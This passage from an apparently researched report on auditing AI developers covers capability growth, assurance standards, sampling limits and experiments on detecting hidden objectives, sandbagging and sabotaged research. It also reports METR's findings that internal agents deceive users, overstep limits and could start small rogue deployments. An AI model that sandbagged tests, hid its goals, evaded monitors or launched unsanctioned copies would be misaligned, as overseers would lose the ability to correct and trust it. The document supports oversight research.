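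The doubling time may be shrinking. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), their main result was that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

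If progress did run twice as fast, the doubling time would halve and the growth factor would be squared, so the 13.5 in the yearly example would become about 180. It would be rash to plan on that number, because the index covers one company and tasks that are easy to check, and METR concedes that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Still, auditors who take d from last year's data could get the growth factor badly wrong if progress has since sped up.

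### Points, doublings and linear growth

Some measures of capability have no doubling time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a doubling time or a percentage increase would be meaningless. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Epoch fixes an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between two models is meaningful. At 14 points a year, the best score would rise by 17.5 points over 15 months, slightly less than the 20 points between those two models.

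The straight line and METR's exponential curve show the same progress on different scales. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is almost exactly what AISI found in METR's data. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If that's right, it makes little sense to ask whether capability "really" grows exponentially, and an auditor should instead ask how the expected harm grows.

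If harm grows linearly, increasing every four months by the amount it started with, it is 4.75 times as large after 15 months, compared with 13.5 times under exponential growth. The risk that started at 4 then needs 16 months to reach 20, so the auditors can rescore it in the next annual plan before it overtakes the other risk. Under linear growth, the last four months of the year account for 47 per cent of the year's expected harm. The difference widens in the second year, when the linear risk grows by another 75 per cent and the exponential one becomes eight times as large.

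If four months pass between one report's cut-off and the next report, the risk doubles under both kinds of growth. The difference between them matters mainly when audits are rare. But even with linear growth, a yearly report with a three-month lag would understate the risk by a factor of almost five by the time the next one came out.

### From capability to risk

A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't automatically twice as dangerous. For cyberattacks, the expected harm per month is the number of attempts, times the share that gets past the safeguards, times the share of those that succeed, times the damage per success. When factors multiply, their growth rates add up, so the doubling time of the harm follows from

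1/d = 1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + …

with a minus sign for any factor that halves. If attempts double every six months and the success rate doubles every twelve, harm doubles every four, since 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. If the developer also improves its safeguards so that the share getting through halves every four months, harm stays level. Should the halving take six months, harm would still double, but only once a year, and the yearly audit with a three-month lag would understate it by a factor of 2.4 at worst.

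Some risks fall between audits, and the old report then overstates them. AISI notes that cyber defenders have become significantly better at finding vulnerabilities with recent models. If software companies fixed vulnerabilities faster than attackers found them, auditors following January's plan would spend days on a danger that had mostly passed.

Use of AI agents can grow faster than their capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values its researchers' use of agents at the company's public prices. For the median researcher, daily use reached $2,400 in October, up 62 per cent from September. At the 90th percentile, it reached $23,000, up 105 per cent. One month's growth doesn't establish a trend, and part of the rise may come from more expensive models. But agents presumably have more opportunities to exceed their permissions as they do more work, so this risk could double within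 weeks even if nobody trained a better model.

The success rate, on the other hand, can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose an attack would take an expert 40 hours, and the odds of success double whenever the model's time horizon doubles. With a horizon of 5 hours, the odds are 1 to 8, a success rate of 11 per cent. If the horizon doubles three times in a year, it reaches 40 hours and the success rate rises to 50 per cent. The horizon has grown eightfold, but the success rate has grown only 4.5-fold. The success rate can't double in the following year, because it would have to reach 100 per cent.

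Harm can also grow faster than capability. If an attack has five steps and each must succeed, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the whole attack 3 per cent of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 80 per cent, it completes the attack 33 per cent of the time, about ten times as often. Auditors therefore can't assume that a capability's doubling time is a cautious estimate of the risk's doubling time.

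Several critics doubt that test results carry over to real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and quotes METR's admission that very few of them penalise mistakes. That matters for cyberattacks, where one mistake can alert the defenders. AISI likewise says its results don't show how models would perform against defended systems. Naam compares the benchmarks with records of actual use. He finds that models achieve 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are more than 30 times as long. He also finds that the length of real tasks models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

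A gap of that size would matter for judging what a model can do today, but a constant gap does not affect the growth formula. Naam's finding of slower growth is the more serious objection, but it depends partly on the success rate required. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46 per cent in October, doubling in seven months. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, equivalent to doubling about every five months. With a doubling time of seven months, the yearly schedule would allow growth by a factor of 4.4.

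### Jumps and saturated tests

The formula assumes smooth growth, but AI models arrive in steps. Before 2026, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. Then a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A doubling time cannot describe a rise from zero. AISI had already tested an earlier version of the same model, so an auditor who waited for a model with a new name would have missed the change.

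More frequent audits shorten the time that a sudden jump in risk after the evidence cut-off goes unnoticed, but they don't make the jump smaller. A safeguard failure can cause such a jump without any gain in capability. If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests and someone publishes a reliable way around them, up to a hundred times as many harmful requests could get through the next day.

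A one-time jump is also hard to distinguish from the start of a faster trend. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large and perhaps unrepeatable increase in training compute might explain it. Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as showing one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the unreleased models ruled out this reading. The estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included the unreleased models. An auditor without access to internal models would therefore have overestimated the doubling time.

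Even experts who follow these measurements closely get the year ahead wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The next Claude Opus model, released two and a half months after the previous one, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Auditors who score the likelihood of risks in January are making the same kind of forecast, often with less data.

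Tests also become too easy to measure growth. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its older set of tasks. AISI's longest cyber task would take an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks of eight hours or more, even though AISI limited how much text it could process per task. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A better model couldn't score higher than Mythos Preview on those six tasks, so an auditor comparing the two results would record no growth.

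## What can an audit promise about finding weaknesses?

Auditors can't promise that an AI developer has no serious weakness, even on the day they stop collecting evidence. They can give a conclusion about what they examined and say how confident they are in it. For example, if they read 299 randomly chosen records and find no sign of a problem, they can be 95 per cent confident that it affects no more than about 1 per cent of all the records, provided they would recognise the problem if they saw it. That condition is hard to meet when auditing AI. In an experiment published in November 2026, people auditing AI safety research fully identified only 17 per cent of the planted faults they encountered.

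### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion should give its readers. Auditors of a company's yearly accounts aim for reasonable assurance, which IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish edition of the worldwide standard, defines as high but not absolute. *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the worldwide standards, explains that a review of accounts, a lighter service, gives only limited assurance.

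IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is probably the standard that fits AI developers best. It applies to almost anything other than past accounts, including whether a company has complied with a law. Under it, an auditor giving limited assurance may examine fewer items than one giving reasonable assurance, rely more on questions to staff, and do little or no testing of the company's controls. For example, to assess whether thieves could copy a model's weights, an auditor giving limited assurance might read the security policy and interview the head of security. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also check the access logs and try to copy the weights from an account that shouldn't be able to.

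The two kinds of conclusion are also worded differently, though a hurried reader could easily take them to mean the same thing. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states an opinion, such as that the company complied with its safety framework. With limited assurance, the auditor says only that it found nothing to suggest the company didn't comply.

The IAASB considers the level of assurance, whether reasonable or limited, a matter of judgement that auditors can't ordinarily quantify. Limited assurance can range from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance, so two auditors could both give a developer limited assurance after very different amounts of work. The standard requires auditors to summarise what they did to help readers judge the level of assurance.

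Auditors who can't get enough evidence may have to withdraw or decline to give a conclusion. A company's refusal to cooperate can also be evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to draw adverse conclusions when a company denies them access without a good reason.

### Why no audit gives certainty

Any audit has limits. IAASA notes that managers may withhold information, deliberately or by mistake, so auditors can never be sure they have seen everything. Auditors are not trained to spot forged documents and have no legal power to search the premises. They also have to finish in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost, so the standard requires them to concentrate on the areas where they most expect problems and do less elsewhere.

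Risk-based audit plans rest on this last instruction, and they have a drawback that readers rarely see. In the invented plan described earlier, the auditors spent 32 days on cyberattacks and 10 on AI agents that exceed their permissions. If they then publish one conclusion about the whole company, it will seem to offer equal assurance about both risks.

Under the auditing standard, a serious error found in a company's accounts after a clean audit is not proof that the auditors did a bad job. They are judged on whether their procedures were adequate in the circumstances. This is fair to accountants, who have detailed rules to follow. The test is harder to apply to AI audits, which still lack such rules, so an auditor who missed a dangerous weakness could nearly always argue that the work was adequate.

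Financial auditors can also ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has in its account, but auditors of AI developers mostly lack this kind of outside confirmation. No outside institution records what a new model can do, and for many questions about internal deployment the only evidence is in the developer's own logs.

### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that auditors give a clean opinion when something is seriously wrong. Textbooks usually express it as a product:

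audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*International Standard on Auditing 200*, an older text from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), defines the three components of audit risk for company accounts. Adapted to an AI developer, inherent risk is the chance that a serious problem would arise if the company had no controls against it. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent the problem or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditors would also miss it. The standard calls audit risk "a function of" these components and mentions that some auditors find a mathematical model useful for planning, but it doesn't print the formula.

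To use the formula, auditors choose the audit risk they will accept, estimate inherent risk and control risk, and work out how thorough their tests must be. Suppose they accept an audit risk of 5 per cent. They estimate the inherent risk that agents seriously exceed their permissions at 50 per cent, and the control risk that the company's monitoring fails at 40 per cent. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 25 per cent, so their tests must have at least a 75 per cent chance of finding the problem.

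Suppose the auditors put the inherent risk at 10 per cent because nobody has yet recorded a case. The permitted detection risk is then 125 per cent, so they needn't test at all. If the inherent risk is really 50 per cent and they do no tests, the audit risk is 20 per cent, four times what they meant to accept. The formula works tolerably for accounts because auditors have seen thousands of similar companies and know roughly how often inventories or debts are wrong. They have no such record for a new AI risk, and if that risk doubles every few months, even a good estimate will soon be too low.

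A cautious auditor could set the inherent risk at 100 per cent. The required chance of detection then rises to 87.5 per cent in this example, or to 95 per cent if the auditor also gives the company no credit for its monitoring. This avoids guesswork but makes the audit much more expensive, and may require a detection rate that nobody can currently reach.

The components may also be less independent than the formula implies. A model that can evade the company's monitoring is probably also better than average at hiding from auditors, especially if the auditors rely on the same logs. A detection rate measured on clumsy violations would then overestimate how often auditors catch the violations that monitoring misses.

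### One date or a whole period

Technology companies often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months.

A developer might require two managers to approve every copy of a model's weights. On 31 May, a Type 1 auditor confirms that the system requires both approvals. A Type 2 auditor checks whether a sample of the copies made from 1 December to 31 May had them. If engineers switched the rule off for two weeks in February to meet a deadline, only the Type 2 auditor has a chance of finding out. Neither report covers anything after 31 May.

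An AI developer might deploy three different models in those six months. The auditors could reach a conclusion about the approval rule for the whole period, but their capability tests would apply only to the version tested, with the tools and safeguards it had that day. IAASB allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. This would be more honest than a single verdict, though harder to summarize. For example, an auditor could give reasonable assurance that the company followed its approval rule from December to May, and limited assurance about one model's abilities on the date it was tested.

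### How many records are enough?

Auditors can rarely read everything, so they take a sample. Suppose a weakness is visible in a share p of all records, and the auditors draw n of them at random. The chance that any one record looks clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors therefore find at least one bad record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a weakness affects 1 per cent of records, auditors who read 100 records have a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and those who read 299 have a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that auditors recognise every bad record they read. If they recognise only half, the rate they can detect falls to 0.5 per cent, and their chance of finding the weakness in 299 records falls to 78 per cent.

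| Share of records that show the weakness | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Records needed if auditors recognise half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The same calculation limits what auditors can conclude from a clean sample. If they find no violations in n records, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 299 records, that limit is 1 per cent. If the developer's agents carry out a million tasks a month, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 violations. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditors would need about three million clean records, which only software could read.

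Sampling is therefore good for finding common weaknesses, such as skipped approvals or frequent near-misses, but nearly useless for finding a single theft. For rare and severe events, auditors learn more by attacking the control themselves, as in the attempt to copy the weights.

Choosing records in batches also weakens the result. An auditor who reads every log from ten random days of the year may read 50,000 records, but if a fault occurred on only three days, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 8 per cent. A sample spread over a year measures the average rate for that year. If violations double every four months, the rate at the end of the year is about 2.4 times the average, so a limit of 1 per cent on the yearly average allows about 2.4 per cent in late December.

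Reading more records doesn't help if the auditors' method can't detect the kind of weakness that is present. Suppose they search the logs for forbidden commands, while an agent gets around its limits by asking another agent with wider permissions to act for it. No forbidden command appears in the logs, so the chance of finding the problem is zero whether they read 299 logs or 299,000. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that their method can't detect the weakness, their overall chance of finding it can't exceed 80 per cent, however many records they read. Once they are near that limit, they would do better to try a different method.

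### When the sample misleads

The formula assumes that auditors draw at random from all the records. If the company picks the 299 records, auditors can't infer anything about the rest from a clean result. This is true even if nobody intends to cheat, since staff asked for examples will naturally choose well-documented ones.

Random selection isn't enough if the company's list is incomplete. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that a developer's flagship product is well controlled without examining a riskier system, such as an internal tool with broader permissions. Auditors can check the list against records that are harder to leave things out of, such as records of total computing time. If the listed training runs account for 70 per cent of that time, auditors should ask what used the other 30 per cent. Brundage and colleagues propose this compute accounting for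 the more demanding audits, but admit that it is technically difficult.

A model can also make the sample unrepresentative by behaving differently under test. In sandbagging, a model hides what it can do so that testers underestimate it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that frontier models can already recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their performance. If a model does this, 10,000 test questions may be useless for predicting its behaviour elsewhere, even though they measure its behaviour in tests very precisely. Questions that look like ordinary use would help, and so would logs of real use, although logs only cover what users have asked for so far.

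### Looking for planted faults

Because the recognition rate matters, researchers have tried to measure it by planting faults and counting how often auditors find them.

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that grades models during training, even where this didn't serve users, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The successful teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, whereas the fourth could only send it messages. The result is encouraging, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

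People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and only one had to be right.

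With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals did worse than the best tool, and one meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22 per cent, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have. Deeper access therefore doesn't necessarily improve detection, although it may well have decided the teams' results in the 2025 game.

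The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, its success rate averaged 51 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know which group that model resembles. Some faults were also very hard to find with certain methods. For example, ordinary conversation rarely exposed the habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation too, they invented users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models.

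Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the question contained a password, and gave the models odd but harmless behaviours as distractions. A second team spent 160 working hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It classified only one model correctly, flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two real ones. In another 80 hours, when it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

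Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it couldn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it before measuring it, without settling whether it was sandbagging. This requires permission to train the model, and it may work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own than on models with a password. Taylor and colleagues offer no general detection rate, because they tested so few models with only one team of auditors.

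The largest of these experiments with human auditors tested whether they could detect sabotaged safety research. Developers increasingly leave such research to AI systems, and auditors may have to rely on the results. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one expert carried out ten research projects honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions designed to reach the wrong conclusion. In one, the expert left out a step that would have made a method work, then reported that the method had failed.

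Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits, each limited to 90 minutes of active work. They had excellent access: the final report, the code, a log of file changes and commands, two audits written by an AI model, and unlimited computing power to repeat experiments. They also knew that about half the projects were sabotaged. Even so, in random pairs of one sabotaged and one honest project, the auditor of the sabotaged project was the more suspicious only 59 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

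Finding the exact fault was even harder. The auditors fully identified it in 17 per cent of cases, partly identified it in 9 per cent, and missed it in 74 per cent. Auditors who found one fault could still miss others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one major fault, but none found the other two.

If auditors recognised bad records in a developer's logs at that rate of 17 per cent, checking 299 records would give them only a 40 per cent chance of finding a weakness that affects 1 per cent of records. Hiring more auditors helps less if they miss the same faults, as these auditors tended to. On a scale that gives half credit for partial answers, a single auditor scored 22 per cent, the best answers of two auditors scored 34 per cent, and combining all three to six auditors per project gave 47 per cent. If all the faults had been equally hard to find and the auditors had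 missed them independently, two auditors would have scored about 39 per cent and the full groups roughly 67 per cent. No auditor even partly identified 16 of the 33 faults.

Although the AI auditors couldn't run experiments, they did somewhat better than the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 per cent of the faults and GPT-6 Astra 26 per cent, but their lead over the humans could be due to chance. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully identified two faults that no human had noticed, so a mixed team would probably find more than people or AI systems alone.

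False alarms are a further problem. Financial auditors can mostly ignore them, because the risk of wrongly reporting an error in a company's accounts is ordinarily insignificant, according to IAASA. But at one threshold of suspicion, the sabotage auditors flagged 51 per cent of the sabotaged projects and 31 per cent of the honest ones. If a developer ran 1,000 projects and ten were sabotaged, auditors would at those rates flag about five of the sabotaged projects and 307 honest ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of their warnings would be justified, and the company would soon stop listening to them.

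These results probably underestimate real auditors in some respects. The auditors had only ninety minutes, and the saboteur knew the honest result before starting, which a real saboteur might not. Expert sabotage is also unusually hard to detect, and auditors should find easier problems, such as a missing approval, far more often than 17 per cent of the time. But the auditors also had advantages they would lack in practice, including a complete and truthful log.

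### Four levels of assurance for AI

The terms "reasonable" and "limited" assurance are vague, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Each level specifies what the auditors see and what they take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors take on trust | What they may say | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; they use the model from outside and see some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
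| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, decision records, sample logs, staff from several departments | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | We reproduced the company's capability tests, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | We see all major training runs, and computing records show no undisclosed run above the agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
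| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks of the hardware itself | Well-studied encryption methods have no unknown flaw | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, with great uncertainty, at a cost of several million dollars a year. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At both levels, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to uncover deliberate deception.

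The column on trust is the most useful part of the scheme, because readers can see from it which assumption would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. The levels deal mainly with deception by the company, but a sandbagging model could mislead both an honest company and its auditors. Auditors at level 2 are supposed to look for sandbagging, though the experience of the team that spent 240 hours on five models suggests that auditors would often get it wrong.

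The levels also describe what goes into an audit, such as time and access, and nobody has measured how many weaknesses auditors find at each level. Brundage and colleagues consider a level 3 conclusion "highly likely to be true", but the sabotage experiment shows that auditors can miss most of a project's faults even with nearly complete access to it. Most auditors currently have no estimate of their own detection rate, but they could get one by having a colleague plant fake violations in a copy of the company's logs. If they found 12 of 20, they would have a rough recognition rate to put into the sampling formula. This estimate could be too high, because the fakes might be easier to spot than real violations.

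### A claim an auditor could defend

Suppose auditors have examined whether a developer's agents exceed their permissions. They have checked that the company's list of tasks is complete, drawn a random sample, and tested themselves on planted violations. They could defend this sentence:

> We read the logs of 299 tasks, chosen at random from the 80,000 that the company's AI agents carried out between 1 December and 31 May. We found no case of an agent exceeding its written permissions. Assuming that we recognise at least half of such cases, as we did in a trial with planted ones, we are 95 per cent confident that no more than 2 per cent of the 80,000 tasks involved a violation of a kind that the logs would show.

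It isn't very reassuring, since 2 per cent of 80,000 is 1,600 violations. A company would much rather publish this sentence, which claims too much:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that the company's AI agents stay within their permissions and that its models are safe.

The auditors found no violations in the sample they checked, but that doesn't prove there were none. They know nothing about the agents' behaviour after 31 May, and they didn't test whether the models are safe.

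## What have outside reviews of AI developers found, and how quickly?

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with AI developers that the catastrophic risk from current models was low, but they have sometimes found that the developer's evidence didn't show this. METR wrote most of the published reviews in 2025 and 2026. In May 2026 it warned that AI agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start running without anyone's knowledge, though only on a small scale. The companies' evidence was two days to 16 weeks old when METR published its reviews. A few of these reviews might count as audits of the lightest kind. The rest were tests of single models or broad assessments without fixed criteria.

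### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might launch copies of itself on the company's computers and keep them working on something nobody had asked for.

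Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It had set out this approach in its *Progress Report* (2025) the previous autumn. Assessing whole companies instead of one model at a time allowed METR to examine internal deployment and repeat the assessment without waiting for a model release.

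METR organised its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, or what harmful actions the agents were capable of, it used six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight (*Progress Report*, 2026). Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, which are the skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

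To assess motive, METR compiled a catalogue of incidents and scored each one for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a restricted environment. Deceptiveness is how much it did to avoid detection, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent that uses a forbidden server and mentions this in its summary would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness. The incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

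The review found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. "Motive" here therefore has a fairly modest meaning. An agent might start a rogue deployment only because it needs more computing power for its assignment.

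An auditor can't use the catalogue to estimate how common such behaviour is. A company that monitors its agents closely and reports honestly will contribute more incidents than one that hardly monitors them, and METR had no count of the tasks in which nothing went wrong. But the catalogue is good evidence that such behaviour occurs, and an auditor could use it to raise a likelihood score that would otherwise be 1.

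To assess opportunity, METR asked whether the companies' safeguards would stop a harmful attempt. The most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks, so people or software reading that reasoning had a good chance of noticing a plot. For this conclusion, METR relied on tests of how well models performed without reasoning, information from the companies about how the models were built, and the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Outside testers spent three weeks testing internal monitoring at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times, according to METR's *Updates*.

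METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. This is reassuring only if the company investigates, because METR's conclusion is much less informative about what agents could do at a company that suspects nothing.

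METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months", which would soon make its conclusion out of date. It tentatively planned to begin a similar exercise in late 2026, eight or nine months after the first. In July, two months after METR published its forecast, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### What the companies could withhold

METR acknowledged that any company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and then left, perhaps because METR had found something embarrassing.

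The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR needs good working relationships with these companies, and it says this affected both the design of the pilot and how hard it fought redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell which of the four had the worst monitoring.

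METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. Its donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR can therefore operate without the companies' money, but it can't assess an internal model unless the developer lets it in. A reader who commented on METR's summary thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That will probably remain true as long as these assessments are voluntary.

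The pilot was still more independent than METR's earlier work. Under some previous agreements, METR had to submit its reports to the company for approval. In the pilot, the companies saw a draft of the public report one week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

The Frontier Risk Report is an outside review but not an audit. METR used non-public information and published a conclusion, but it didn't measure any company's practices against stated criteria or give a verdict on any individual company. A Google board member could learn from the report that the industry has a problem, but not whether Google's own controls were good enough.

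### Sabotage risk at Anthropic in 2025

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits. Anthropic argues for a claim about risk in each report, and METR checks the argument with access to unpublished material.

The first concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that these models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data. They gave three main reasons for rating the risk so low. The models were unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted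 from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the overall conclusion and the first of these claims, and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model might follow a bad goal by something like instinct, without ever writing the goal in its chain of thought, so people reading it wouldn't find the goal there. A model might also recognise a test without reasoning about it, and behave well during the test. METR thought Anthropic had been too confident on both points, but that the models were too limited for this to create a significant risk.

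METR's most useful contribution may have been to ask for details about Anthropic's claim that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions could learn to stop writing them down while still having them. When Anthropic looked again, it found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of its report.

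METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4 than earlier models, although it used them to judge how capable the new model could be. METR also wanted to check the company's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one volunteer by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

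The published review also understates how much METR criticised. An earlier version contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one contains 9 minor and 3 significant, because Anthropic fixed many of them in between. The fixes are good for safety, but a reader who wants to know how well Anthropic assesses risk without help would learn more from the first version. METR handled this better in 2026, when it published separate reviews of two versions of the risk report for the newer model Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and the other review covers the revised version of 3 March.

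Brundage and colleagues count this review as an audit at their lowest level of assurance, which seems fair. METR examined specific claims, rated the evidence and reasoning for each on a stated scale, and published its conclusions. But it reviewed a document and relied on Anthropic for nearly everything it knew about how the company trains and monitors its models.

### The right conclusion on poor evidence

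In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and agreed with the conclusion, but considered the evidence for it inadequate.

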